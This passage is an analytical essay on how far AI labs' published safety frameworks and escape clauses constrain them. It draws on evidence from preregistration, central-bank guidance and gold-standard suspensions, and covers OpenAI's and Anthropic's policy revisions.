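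The minimum targets are the closest thing in this research to a lab's stated condition, but a later study was less encouraging about rules that people write for themselves. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, ran controlled experiments with senior executives who had to decide whether to abandon a failing new product. Neither committing at launch to a stopping rule of their own nor getting better information did much to make the executives stop. Committing to a predetermined rule helped more, and giving the decision to somebody new helped slightly more than that, though no procedure completely removed the bias toward continuing. Pala and colleagues explain that managers distort information to justify staying committed, so the procedures that worked best relied less on the managers' reading of the information.

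It isn't clear why self-set targets worked in one study and not in the other. People who write their own rule may make it too lenient or feel free to reinterpret it, but neither result establishes that.

The research has also been hard to replicate. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Simonson and Staw's work, a failed one by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021. That attempt concerned the effects of holding people accountable, so it neither confirms nor refutes the finding about minimum targets. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) raises a more basic doubt. It reports an attempt to repeat the 1976 experiment that first demonstrated escalation. The 365 participants showed no sign of escalation and invested more in the more promising projects. If people don't generally cling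 to failing projects, there is less need for stopping rules.

Pala and colleagues object that a stopping condition set beforehand discourages people from working out what has gone wrong. Suppose a supermarket chain decides to close any branch whose sales fall by 20 percent, and then roadworks block the entrance to one branch for six months. Under the rule, the branch must close even though the problem is temporary. A manager would be right to ignore the rule here, but a manager who is merely attached to a branch will also find a temporary problem to blame for its falling sales.

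### Heart trials before and after registration

A clinical trial measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and side effects. Researchers judge the treatment by one of these, called the primary outcome. To stop them from choosing it after seeing the data, US law requires them to enter their primary and secondary outcomes in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry created under a 1997 law.

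*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) and each costing more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onward. All of the later trials had registered before publication, while none of the earlier ones had.

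In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant positive effect on a cardiovascular measure that the researchers had not chosen as the primary outcome. If they had been free to present that measure as the main result, nearly half of the trials could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin examined several other possible causes of the fall. Comparing new drugs with effective drugs instead of placebos makes a benefit harder to show, but the share of trials using placebos hardly changed, at 60 percent before 2000 and 64 percent after. Industry money doesn't explain the fall either, since companies had contributed funds or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials and would presumably have preferred good results. Kaplan and Irvin take two other explanations more seriously. Ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add,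 and the institute had become directly involved in running nearly 80 percent of the later trials.

Registration and the year 2000 coincide exactly in this sample, so no statistical analysis of it could separate the effect of registration from the effects of everything else that changed around that time. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design cannot show causation. They also list 12 of the 25 later trials as first funded before 1997, so those trials began before the registry existed. The researchers on those trials committed to the primary outcome before publication, but the registry can't show that they did so before the trial started.

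Low success rates are also common among the largest trials in general. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* looked at 120 of them and found that 33, just over a quarter, had a significant primary result in favor of the treatment. Some of the apparent effect of registration may therefore come from running big, careful trials. A fall from 57 percent to 8 is large enough that registration probably contributed, but this study can't show how much.

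Comparisons of preregistered and other studies in psychology have had mixed results. *Preregistration in practice* summarizes three that found a lower rate of positive results among preregistered studies: 64 percent against 79, 48 against 66, and 44 against 96. The last and largest gap is for registered reports, whose plans reviewers assess before the researchers collect any data. The journal also promises to publish an accepted study whatever it finds, so the gap reflects both outside review and the publication of disappointing results that might otherwise not have appeared. *Preregistration in practice* also reports its own comparison, which did not find a lower rate among preregistered studies.

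### Registered plans that nobody checked

Registration lets readers compare a trial's plan with its published results, but somebody has to make the comparison. In autumn 2015, a team based at Oxford did so for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines. CONSORT allows researchers to change their outcomes after a trial begins, as long as they declare and explain the change.

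*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials. The published papers correctly reported 76 percent of the primary outcomes in the plans and 55 percent of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without declaring them as new. The team did not judge motives or whether the changes affected a trial's conclusions, and many of the changes probably did not. An earlier review of eight studies, which Goldacre and colleagues cite, found that switching outcomes favored significant results in half of the trials. Some of the switching was evidently self-serving, but much of it may have been careless.

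The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *The Lancet* printed most of its letters, after an average delay of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* replied that specifying outcomes in advance is important but "not an altar at which to worship". That reply does not address the team's complaint, because the team had counted every declared change as correct.

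The reply from the *New England Journal of Medicine* matters more for anyone hoping to rely on published commitments. The journal said that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registry and the protocol, the detailed plan of the trial. That is true in principle, but the comparison took the team between one and seven hours per trial, and only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol written before the trial began. For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol, a discrepancy that few doctors reading about a new drug would have discovered.

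Psychology has much the same problem. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) studied the first articles to carry a "Preregistered" badge in *Psychological Science*, published between 2015 and 2017. Researchers earned the badge by declaring that a public plan existed, and nobody at the journal reviewed the plans. Of 38 plans, 4 were too hard to identify with confidence and 7 lacked basic details, such as a sample size or a statistical analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, 2 followed the plan completely and 1 disclosed every departure. The other 24 contained at least one departure that the researchers did not fully disclose, most often in the analysis or the rules for excluding participants.

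Some of these departures were minor. One research team had planned to recruit 80 children and mistakenly recruited one more, which it disclosed. Claesen and colleagues counted copying errors as departures, but not cases where the plan was only vaguer than the article. Their sample is small, and it covers researchers who were trying out a new practice, so adherence to plans may have improved since.

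More recent studies suggest little improvement. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers, 28 percent of its sample, either kept to their plans or disclosed every departure. Of the 35 preregistered reviews covered by *Transparency in Cognitive Training Meta-analyses*, 12 differed from their plans on the outcomes of interest, and authors mentioned such changes in only 17 percent of cases.

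Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, checked 2,006 sports-science articles published in 2024, of which 201 were preregistered. Of these, 134 stated a hypothesis, but in 93 cases the original plan contained a different hypothesis or none. For most of the 134, then, a reader would have had no grounds for the natural assumption that the researchers had predicted the result. The results fully supported the hypothesis in 45 percent of the preregistered papers and 57 percent of the others. The team calls this difference negligible and suggests that it may be so small partly because researchers failed to follow their plans.

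Bennett and colleagues had preregistered their own study and departed from the plan in several ways. For example, they had planned to double-check a tenth of their data but double-checked all of it. Their article lists the changes with reasons, so a reader can see that the extra checking made the results more reliable. They also reported that 10 percent of the articles were preregistered, although they had predicted at least 15 percent. Disclosing all this took only a short section of the article, so lack of space is a poor explanation for the silence of so many other authors.

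### Unemployment thresholds at two central banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks cut interest rates almost to zero. They could still encourage people to borrow and spend by promising to keep rates low. In December 2012 the US Federal Reserve added a numerical condition to its promise. The Bank of England did the same in August 2013, soon after Mark Carney became its governor.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
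|---|---|---|
| Date of the promise | 12 December 2012 | 7 August 2013 |
| Interest rate | 0 to 0.25 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Unemployment at the time | 7.7 percent | 7.8 percent |
| Unemployment threshold | 6.5 percent | 7 percent |
| When the bank expected to reach it | around mid-2015 | 2016 |
| When unemployment reached it | April 2014 | three months to February 2014 |
| Date the bank replaced the guidance | 19 March 2014 | 12 February 2014 |
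| Next rise in interest rates | December 2015 | November 2017 |

The Federal Reserve said it would keep its rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent. The commitment applied only while the Fed projected inflation of no more than 2.5 percent one to two years ahead and longer-term inflation expectations remained stable.

The Bank of England promised not to raise its rate at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent, but listed three "knockouts", any of which would end the promise early. The first would apply if the Bank's interest-rate committee thought inflation would more likely than not be at least 2.5 percent 18 to 24 months later. The second would apply if medium-term expectations of inflation were no longer sufficiently stable. The third would apply if a separate Bank committee, responsible for financial stability, found that low rates threatened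 that stability in a way that regulators could not contain. The people who set interest rates were therefore not the only judges of their own conditions.

Both banks called these numbers thresholds, not triggers. Reaching one would make the bank consider raising rates but would not oblige it to.

Unemployment then fell much faster than either bank had expected. In Britain, companies hired many more people even though output per worker was stagnant, and in the United States part of the fall came from people leaving the labor force. Unemployment neared the thresholds while both economies were still weak.

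In December 2013 the Federal Reserve softened its guidance, saying it would probably keep interest rates near zero well after unemployment fell below 6.5 percent. In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7 percent, it dropped the 6.5 percent threshold and said it would consider a wide range of information about jobs, inflation and financial conditions. It added that its intentions had not changed. Narayana Kocherlakota, a member of its committee, voted against the new wording, partly because he thought it created uncertainty about policy.

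The Bank of England replaced its guidance only six months after making the promise, when the latest unemployment figure was 7.1 percent. It said that the economy still had spare capacity worth 1 to 1.5 percent of national output, that there was room to use up more of it before raising rates, and that rises would be gradual when they came. The next change in rates was instead a cut, in August 2016.

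Neither bank raised rates early, so neither broke its promise. But keeping it was a weak test of sincerity, because the promise ruled out a rise that neither bank wanted and left both free to do almost anything once unemployment reached the threshold.

The decision to replace the numbers is more informative. The banks may have replaced them because they had become awkward, since investors would start to expect higher rates as unemployment neared the threshold. Or they may have done so because unemployment, which was always a stand-in for the health of the economy, had stopped being a good one. The second explanation has more support, because both banks had warned from the beginning that they would not decide based on unemployment alone, and they kept rates low long afterward, as the weak economy seemed to require. But neither had said beforehand what would make it give up on unemployment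 as a guide. The Bank of England had tried to anticipate problems by writing three knockouts, but it replaced its guidance for a reason that was not among them.

This is a reason not to read too much into a mismatch. The banks had large staffs of economists forecasting a number that had been measured for decades, yet they misjudged by a year or more when it would reach a level they had chosen. AI labs have to forecast abilities they have only recently learned to test for, so some of the conditions they publish will probably turn out to be badly chosen.

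### Applying the evidence to AI labs

Labs write their own scaling policies, so they are more like the executives who set their own stopping rules than those who committed to a predetermined one. If those experiments are a fair guide, a lab's own rule will restrain it less than a rule written by a legislature or standards body would, and less than a decision by people who had no part in the original plan. But companies may respond differently from the individuals in these experiments. Staff may hold one another to a written rule, which a lone participant can't do, or investors may press for a change far harder than any experimenter could. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

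The medical evidence suggests that outsiders need the old commitment, the facts to compare it with, and someone willing to compare them. The old commitment is the easiest to obtain. Anthropic publishes a record of its changes, and METR and AGORA track several companies' commitments, so a determined reader can usually find out what a lab used to say. But no official registry keeps dated copies of AI labs' promises, and a lab can replace the text on its own website at any time.

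The facts are harder to get for an AI lab than for a central bank. Anyone could check the unemployment figures, because government statisticians published them every month and neither central bank could alter them. The results that show whether a model has reached a capability threshold mostly come from the lab that built it, so an outsider can see that the lab has changed its policy but may be unable to tell whether the event named in the old policy had happened. Goldacre and colleagues had better information, because they had the published results of every trial they checked and found a public record of what each had planned to measure.

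Labs also reverse themselves too rarely for Kaplan and Irvin's methods to work. Kaplan and Irvin could not have learned anything about registration from a single heart trial with a disappointing result. They needed 55 trials to find a pattern, and they still couldn't explain it with certainty. Anyone judging a lab has perhaps a handful of reversals, each with its own circumstances, and so needs to examine each one in detail.

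Most of the researchers who departed from their plans had made those plans public, evidently without much fear that anyone would read them. When the Oxford team read the plans and wrote to the five journals, two printed none of its letters. A published condition is likely to restrain a lab only if someone outside the company is responsible for comparing the condition with what the lab did, has access to the test results, and can make the company answer for any difference.

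## Four kinds of clause and how a reversal can relate to each

Anyone who compares a lab's conduct with its published conditions first has to work out which sentences in the policy are conditions. Sentences that look alike can commit a lab to very different things. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a convenient place to learn the differences, because the version of 15 April 2025 contains four kinds of clause:

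- A tightening trigger obliges the lab to become stricter if some event happens.
- An escape clause allows the lab to become less strict if some event happens, usually because competitors have not followed.
- An amendment right lets the lab change the policy, with no condition attached.
- A statement of expectation predicts what the lab will do without promising it.

### Telling the clauses apart

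OpenAI's strongest tightening trigger concerns Critical capabilities, which would open up a new way of causing severe harm. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In cybersecurity, a model can count as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

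The clause is fairly clear about the event and the response, but not about when the halt ends. OpenAI writes the standard, so it decides when the halt is over. Read literally, the clause lets development resume once somebody has written down what adequate safeguards would be, although the framework elsewhere also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The clause first applied in 2026, when OpenAI designated a model as Critical for the first time because of its cybersecurity skills, in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A reader in 2025 could not have told from the clause whether to expect a halt of days or of years.

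Escape clauses can look like amendment rights when people quote them in part. In its announcement of the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line, including from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. Taken alone, the line names a triggering event but sets no limits on what OpenAI may do afterward. The announcement then immediately lists limits on the adjustment, and these make it an escape clause worth analyzing.

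The opposite mistake is to read an amendment right as a set of conditions. OpenAI's amendment right is hard to misread, since the company just calls the framework a living document that it will update. Anthropic also calls its third scaling policy a living document, but it adds that it will update the policy as it learns about AI capabilities and risks, develops safety measures, and gains experience in an industry where the risks depend on many developers. This clause covers every revision the company could make, because it would fail to apply only if Anthropic stopped learning about AI and stopped noticing its competitors, which won't happen. A later revision that cites one of these reasons therefore doesn't show that Anthropic foresaw it.

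A statement of expectation is harder to judge. In 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models, and it wrote that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework after concluding that Astra might already be at the Critical level. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at that level, apparently before the new version was ready. If so, OpenAI's expectation was wrong, but it didn't break a promise.

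The statement still has some value as evidence, because it showed readers in 2025 that OpenAI regarded its rules for Critical models as provisional. A rewrite at this point is therefore no surprise. But OpenAI did not indicate whether the update would make the rules stricter or looser, so the statement is consistent with either doubling the safeguards or abolishing them.

### Triggered, foreseen, permitted or uncovered

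Once an outsider has sorted the clauses, the next job is to compare them with what the lab did. Suppose a lab has published this policy:

> We give outside testers ninety days with every new model before we release it. If a competitor releases a comparable model without any outside testing, we may shorten this to thirty days. We may revise this policy.

A year later, the lab releases a model after only thirty days of testing. How this relates to the policy depends on what else happened.

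If a competitor had released a comparable untested model that spring, that release met the condition in the lab's escape clause, and the lab did what it had said it might do.

If the lab explains its reversal by saying that a competitor is about to release such a model, it is giving a kind of reason it had named in advance. But it shortened the tests before the release that was supposed to justify doing so.

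If the lab explains that outside testers have become too expensive, the policy merely permitted the reversal, because only its final sentence, the amendment right, covers the change. Without that sentence in the policy, the reversal would be uncovered.

A reversal can also go further than the triggered clause allows. Suppose the competitor releases an untested model and the lab responds by dropping outside tests altogether. The escape clause allows only the cut from ninety days to thirty, so the lab must rely on its amendment right for the cut from thirty to zero. The lab will naturally cite the competitor's release, and readers may not notice that the release explains only part of the change.

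A tightening trigger is often the clause that the lab reverses. If a lab promised to halt development at some threshold but carries on after reaching it, the event has happened without the stated response. That reversal is uncovered, or merely permitted if the lab changed its policy first.

The method used earlier for narrow and vague conditions gives a rough idea of how much evidence each relation provides. The figures below are again invented. They assume a lab that has both an escape clause and an amendment right, and an observer who starts with even odds that the lab is sincere.

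| Relation | Chance if sincere | Chance if making excuses | Probability of sincerity afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Foreseen in kind | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Merely permitted | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

The table has no row for uncovered reversals because a lab with an amendment right can't make one.

A triggered clause is the best evidence of the three, but only if the lab did not expect the event when it wrote the clause and could not cause it. For many escape clauses, it is doubtful that both conditions hold.

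A reversal that was foreseen in kind is evidence both for and against the lab having changed course on principle. The lab plainly did not invent its concern for the occasion, because it had published the same concern earlier. But it had also published what would justify acting on that concern, and then acted without that justification. A reason already in print is also convenient for a lab that needs an excuse, so the table gives such a lab a fairly high chance of making this kind of reversal.

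When a lab reverses course before the stated event has happened, the credit it deserves depends on the details. If the event was so badly defined that it could never quite happen, or if waiting for it would have defeated the purpose, the reversal deserves nearly as much credit as a triggered one. If the event was easy to check and simply had not occurred, the reversal is closer to an ordinary mismatch. Admitting that the event has not happened also counts in the lab's favor, since a lab looking for an excuse would rather let readers assume that it has.

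An amendment right fits any reversal, so the fall from 0.50 to 0.39 in the last row is entirely due to the reversal not matching the more specific clause. An observer should therefore draw about the same conclusion about motives from a reversal that no clause covers as from one covered only by an amendment right. A lab that makes an uncovered reversal has behaved worse in another respect, since it broke an unqualified promise, but people break promises for good reasons as well as bad ones.

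### The escape clauses that labs have written

Escape clauses are almost as old as scaling policies. A week after Anthropic published its first policy, METR (then called ARC Evals) published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It suggested that labs write some flexibility into their policies to reduce the risk that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones went ahead as fast as they could, which could leave the world less safe than if nobody had adopted a policy.

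Under METR's model wording, a lab may continue scaling when its own policy would otherwise require it to stop, but only under certain conditions. It must believe that other developers' continued scaling poses unacceptably high risks, and it must have exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive advocacy for regulation. While it continues, it must keep working with governments on immediate limits that would apply to every developer, itself included.

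The lab must also tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe. It must make clear that AI systems, including its own, already pose catastrophic risks, and it must be accountable for going ahead. A lab could hardly do this while advertising the same models as safe.

Karnofsky's 2024 paper on if-then commitments suggested a much shorter clause, under which a lab might stop keeping its commitments if somebody who did not keep them was close to building more capable models. OpenAI's 2018 Charter treats a similar event in the opposite way. It promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a careful rival that is close to success and start helping it. The clauses differ in whether the lab trusts the rival, so both depend on one lab's opinion of another.

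OpenAI's 2025 clause is more precise than Karnofsky's and asks for a much smaller confession than METR's.

| | METR's model clause | OpenAI's competitor clause |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Others' scaling poses unacceptable risks, and the lab has exhausted other ways to prevent them | Another developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards |
| Judge | The lab | OpenAI, which must "rigorously confirm" the event |
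| Permitted response | Continue scaling | Adjust the safeguards required in that area of capability |
| What the lab must disclose | That its own scaling is no longer safe | That it is making the adjustment |
| Audience | Employees, board and authorities | The public |
| Main limit | Keep working for restrictions on all developers | No meaningful increase in overall risk, and safeguards better than the other developer's |
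| Return to the original rule | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Outsiders can only partly observe the event in OpenAI's clause. Anyone can see that a competitor has released a model, but judging whether its safeguards are comparable takes testing and often inside knowledge. OpenAI's announcement mentioned only competitors that release such a system, but the framework also covers competitors that only develop one, which outsiders may never hear about.

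OpenAI must also judge that its adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This condition has a reasonable basis, since criminals who can already get dangerous help from one company's model gain little when a second model becomes equally helpful. But small increases add up when several companies reason this way. If five labs relax their safeguards, and each adds 2 percent to the total risk and considers that negligible, together they raise it by about 10 percent.

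OpenAI explains the last limit, that it will stay more protective than the other developer, as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. The limit would work well between two labs that had both adopted it, because neither could drop below the other. But if a third company has no such rule, both labs could lower their safeguards until they were slightly better than those of the most careless company in the industry, and still comply. The other requirement, about overall risk, would then have to be the main thing preventing this.

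OpenAI may not need the competitor clause. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, the framework has it consider, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. A careless competitor could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient in an ordinary review, and the duty to announce an adjustment applies only to the competitor clause. If a rule is loose enough, a lab can relax its practice without claiming an exception. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the related criticism that the framework generally does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

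Google DeepMind took a looser approach in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. This warning is about halfway between an escape clause and an amendment right. It describes a kind of event but doesn't specify a competitor, a capability or how similar the other safeguards must be, and it doesn't require Google DeepMind to announce anything.

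Meta's framework of the same month made competitors' conduct part of the threshold by asking whether Meta's model would uniquely enable someone to cause a catastrophe. If another company's model already offers the same help, Meta's model could fall below the threshold without any change to the policy. OpenAI avoided this in its threshold for helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. Competitors' releases of dangerous models don't change that baseline, so OpenAI has to use another part of its framework if it wants to respond to them.

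No lab appears to have formally invoked a competitor clause as of early December 2026. OpenAI's clause requires it to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, so it could not properly use the clause in secret. When Astra reached the Critical level, the company described strengthening its protections and did not claim a right to lower them to match a competitor. OpenAI may drop the clause in the rewrite it announced in August. Anthropic's policy also contained an escape clause before February 2026, when the company rewrote the policy instead of invoking the clause.

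### What makes an escape clause believable

Economists have long thought about escape clauses, because governments also make promises that an emergency can make very hard to keep. Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its currency for a fixed amount of gold. Britain suspended this promise in 1797 during its wars with France, and the United States did so during the Civil War. Each later resumed exchanging its currency for gold at the old price, Britain in 1821 and the United States in 1879.

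The economists Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland argue that these suspensions were part of the rule, not violations of it. On their account, people understood the promise to mean the government would pay in gold except in a serious emergency, and would return to the old price afterward. A government with this reputation could borrow in wartime on better terms than one whose creditors expected it to print money forever.

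Their account suggests what to look for in an escape clause. The public must be able to tell whether the emergency is real, or the government could declare one whenever its debts became inconvenient. The government must not have caused the emergency itself as a way out of the promise. It must also return to the rule when the emergency ends. It helps if returning is painful, as it was for Britain, because a government that was only pretending would be unlikely to go through with it.

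In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model of central banking, a government gives control of monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but it can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. Without a penalty, the government would overrule the banker constantly, and the arrangement would not restrain it. If overruling were impossible, the country would be stuck with a bad policy in a crisis. With a moderate penalty, the government accepts the banker's decisions in normal times and overrules them only when the economy suffers a large shock.

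METR's duty to confess can be seen as a burden of this kind. A lab that tells the authorities that its own models pose an immediate danger of catastrophe invites regulation, lawsuits and resignations, so it would do this only if it thought stopping would be much worse. OpenAI's public acknowledgement is a smaller burden, though journalists and competitors would certainly notice it.

A clause can also be too hard to use. Karnofsky has come to think that METR's wording relied too much on tests for dangerous capabilities. A lab may spend years unable to show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. During that time it could not honestly declare an immediate catastrophic risk, so it could not use the clause, even though its policy might still require it to stop.

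The labs' clauses differ most from the gold standard in how they handle the return to the rule. Wars end, usually on a date everyone knows, but a competitor's release may have no end, and if the competitor has published its model's weights, nobody can recall them. Neither METR's wording nor OpenAI's mentions returning to the original safeguards, so a lab that relaxed a rule under either could keep it relaxed indefinitely without breaking its word. Labs could partly fix this by setting an expiry date, so that an exception lapsed after, say, six months unless the lab published fresh evidence about the competitor.

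### Whether a lab can trigger its own clause

The gold-standard governments had a poor excuse if they had started the war themselves, and an AI lab can likewise help cause the condition it cites. Suppose a lab releases a powerful model in January. A competitor starts losing customers, its investors complain, and it brings its next model forward by cutting the time for safety tests. In June the first lab correctly points out that a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and then relaxes its own.

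The competitor chose to cut the tests, perhaps to the first lab's regret, but the first lab's January release made that choice more likely. Outsiders can verify that the competitor released the model, but they can't observe what the competitor would have done if the first lab had waited.

Suppose a careless release by a competitor has a 0.8 chance of happening within two years if the lab races, and a 0.5 chance if it holds back. An observer who starts with even odds that the lab was racing, and then learns only that the careless release happened, should lower the probability that the lab was holding back to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.38. So the event that is supposed to excuse the lab is weak evidence that the lab had been racing. The observer can also check the order and speed of the lab's own releases, which are public.

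A competitor clause is also weaker evidence if the lab has many competitors and little influence over any of them, as it might say in its defense. If six competitors each have a 30 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model without good safeguards, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7^6, or 88 percent. A lab that writes a competitor clause in those circumstances can expect to be able to use it. If the lab has a lot of influence over its competitors, it can help to bring the event about, and if it has very little, the event will probably happen anyway. The 0.78 in the earlier table is too high for a triggered clause in either case.

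METR's wording deals with a lab's influence over its competitors better than OpenAI's does. Before invoking METR's clause, a lab has to exhaust other ways of preventing the risk from its competitors. One of those ways is to stop pushing them to go faster, so a lab that had spent the previous year racing would find it hard to claim it had tried everything. OpenAI's clause has no comparable requirement. A lab that wanted to add one could promise to use the clause only if someone else had been first to release a model at the relevant capability level.

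### Promises that the lab can revise

The burden of invoking an escape clause restrains a lab only if there is no easier way out. A lab that also has the right to amend its policy can delete the rule instead of declaring an exception to it, without admitting that its work is unsafe. Every major scaling policy lets the lab amend it in some way, so the demanding duties in METR's model clause may have had little effect even on a lab that copied them word for word.

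Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure and has long criticized AI companies, argues that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He thinks Anthropic should have described its RSP as an internal document, published for openness, that made no promise about what the company would do in the future.

Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, disagrees that the company could revise it whenever it liked. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. He would like revisions to remain somewhat difficult, though less so than this one. He also wants people to judge them by whether the new rules are better, instead of starting from a presumption against any loosening.

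Habryka is right about the text. A promise to pause that the company can withdraw at any time, for any reason, leaves it free to do anything, so anyone who relied on the promise was actually relying on something else, such as the company's character or its fear of embarrassment. But those things can restrain people too. A year of argument is a cost in Lohmann's sense, and nobody would have needed to spend a year changing the policy if it had meant nothing.

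If excuses tend to come late and in a hurry, the length of the process also counts against the change being one, since somebody had been advocating it for twelve months. It could still be a response to commercial pressure that had been building for just as long.

A weakness in Karnofsky's reply is that outsiders could not have known about the year of effort until it was over. They could see in the policy that Anthropic had the right to amend it, but not how hard that right was to use. One difficult revision also doesn't show that the next will be difficult. After the rewrite, Anthropic issued four more versions in less than five months. Those changes were smaller, so it makes sense that they took less time, but the difficulty evidently depends on what the company's leaders think of the change, and an amendment they all wanted might go through in a few weeks.

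OpenAI's framework has few formal obstacles to change. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a deputy then decides, and can also make decisions without the group. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one year at a time. The board oversees the process through a committee and can reverse a decision.

Labs could adopt several arrangements between an unlimited right to amend their policies and no such right. In its 2023 guidance, METR asks developers to make sure that policy changes don't happen "in a rushed or opaque way". A lab could meet that request by announcing a change ninety days before it took effect, or by applying it only to models that it had not yet begun to train. Either rule would let the lab correct its mistakes, but would make the amendment right much less useful to a lab with alarming new test results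 and a launch planned for the following week.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days.

The Seoul companies had already promised to explain their changes, but a developer that breaks the Californian law can face a penalty. The developer still justifies a change only after deciding to make it.

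SB 53 goes a small way toward requiring conditions in advance. The framework must describe how the developer revises it, including any criteria that trigger updates. A developer could respond by listing specific events and its response to each. But the word "any" also allows a developer with no criteria to list none, and one that promises to update its framework "as the science evolves" has arguably complied.

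The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI works in much the same way. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory that updates its framework must record how and why in a dated changelog. It must also send the new version to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days. The AI Office therefore has a dated series of each signatory's promises that officials could compare, although this is not a public registry.

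Both sets of rules require developers to state in advance what would trigger tighter safeguards, by describing the thresholds they use to identify dangerous models and the safeguards they would apply. Developers don't have to state in advance what would lead them to weaken a safeguard. They only have to give reasons afterward, even though outsiders have most reason to suspect an excuse when a safeguard is weakened.

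A company can also make some of its promises outside the document that the law covers. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. In it, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said that it includes internal practices that go beyond the law. If only the governance framework counts legally, OpenAI might be able to weaken one of those extra practices without having to publish a justification. Regulators could disagree, and nobody seems to have tested the point.

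OpenAI states in the governance framework that it will update the document as its processes and regulatory requirements change. New regulations are public, so outsiders can check whether one was introduced and what it required. But OpenAI can change its own processes and then cite that change as its reason for updating the framework. The justification would be accurate and on time, yet readers still wouldn't know why the company had changed its processes.

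## Conditions that were met and what the labs then did

Anthropic's policy set conditions for tightening its safeguards well before any law required them, and in May 2025 the company acted on one. This is probably the clearest case of an AI lab doing something expensive because it had said it would, although even here the link between the commitment and the action is weaker than it first appears.

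### Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show that any model notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold. Anthropic had to identify the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and find strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to check that people with a realistic attacker's resources could not get much more out of the model, and forecast how far the results might change before the next round of tests.

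If Anthropic could not show all this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would apply the safeguards for the third of its AI Safety Levels (ASL-3) and check that the model did not need those for the fourth.

This version took effect on 14 May 2025, only eight days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4. But the company's record of changes lists nothing affecting this rule in either of that spring's revisions, so the rule was evidently not written for the launch. In a footnote, Anthropic had anticipated the situation that arose, warning that for a substantial period models might be "not demonstrably close" to a threshold while the company still could not rule out the risk.

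The threshold concerned helping novices make chemical or biological weapons, and at that time it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold that Anthropic could rule out its having crossed it. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tasks used as proxies for this ability, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 was over the threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it launched the model with the ASL-3 safeguards.

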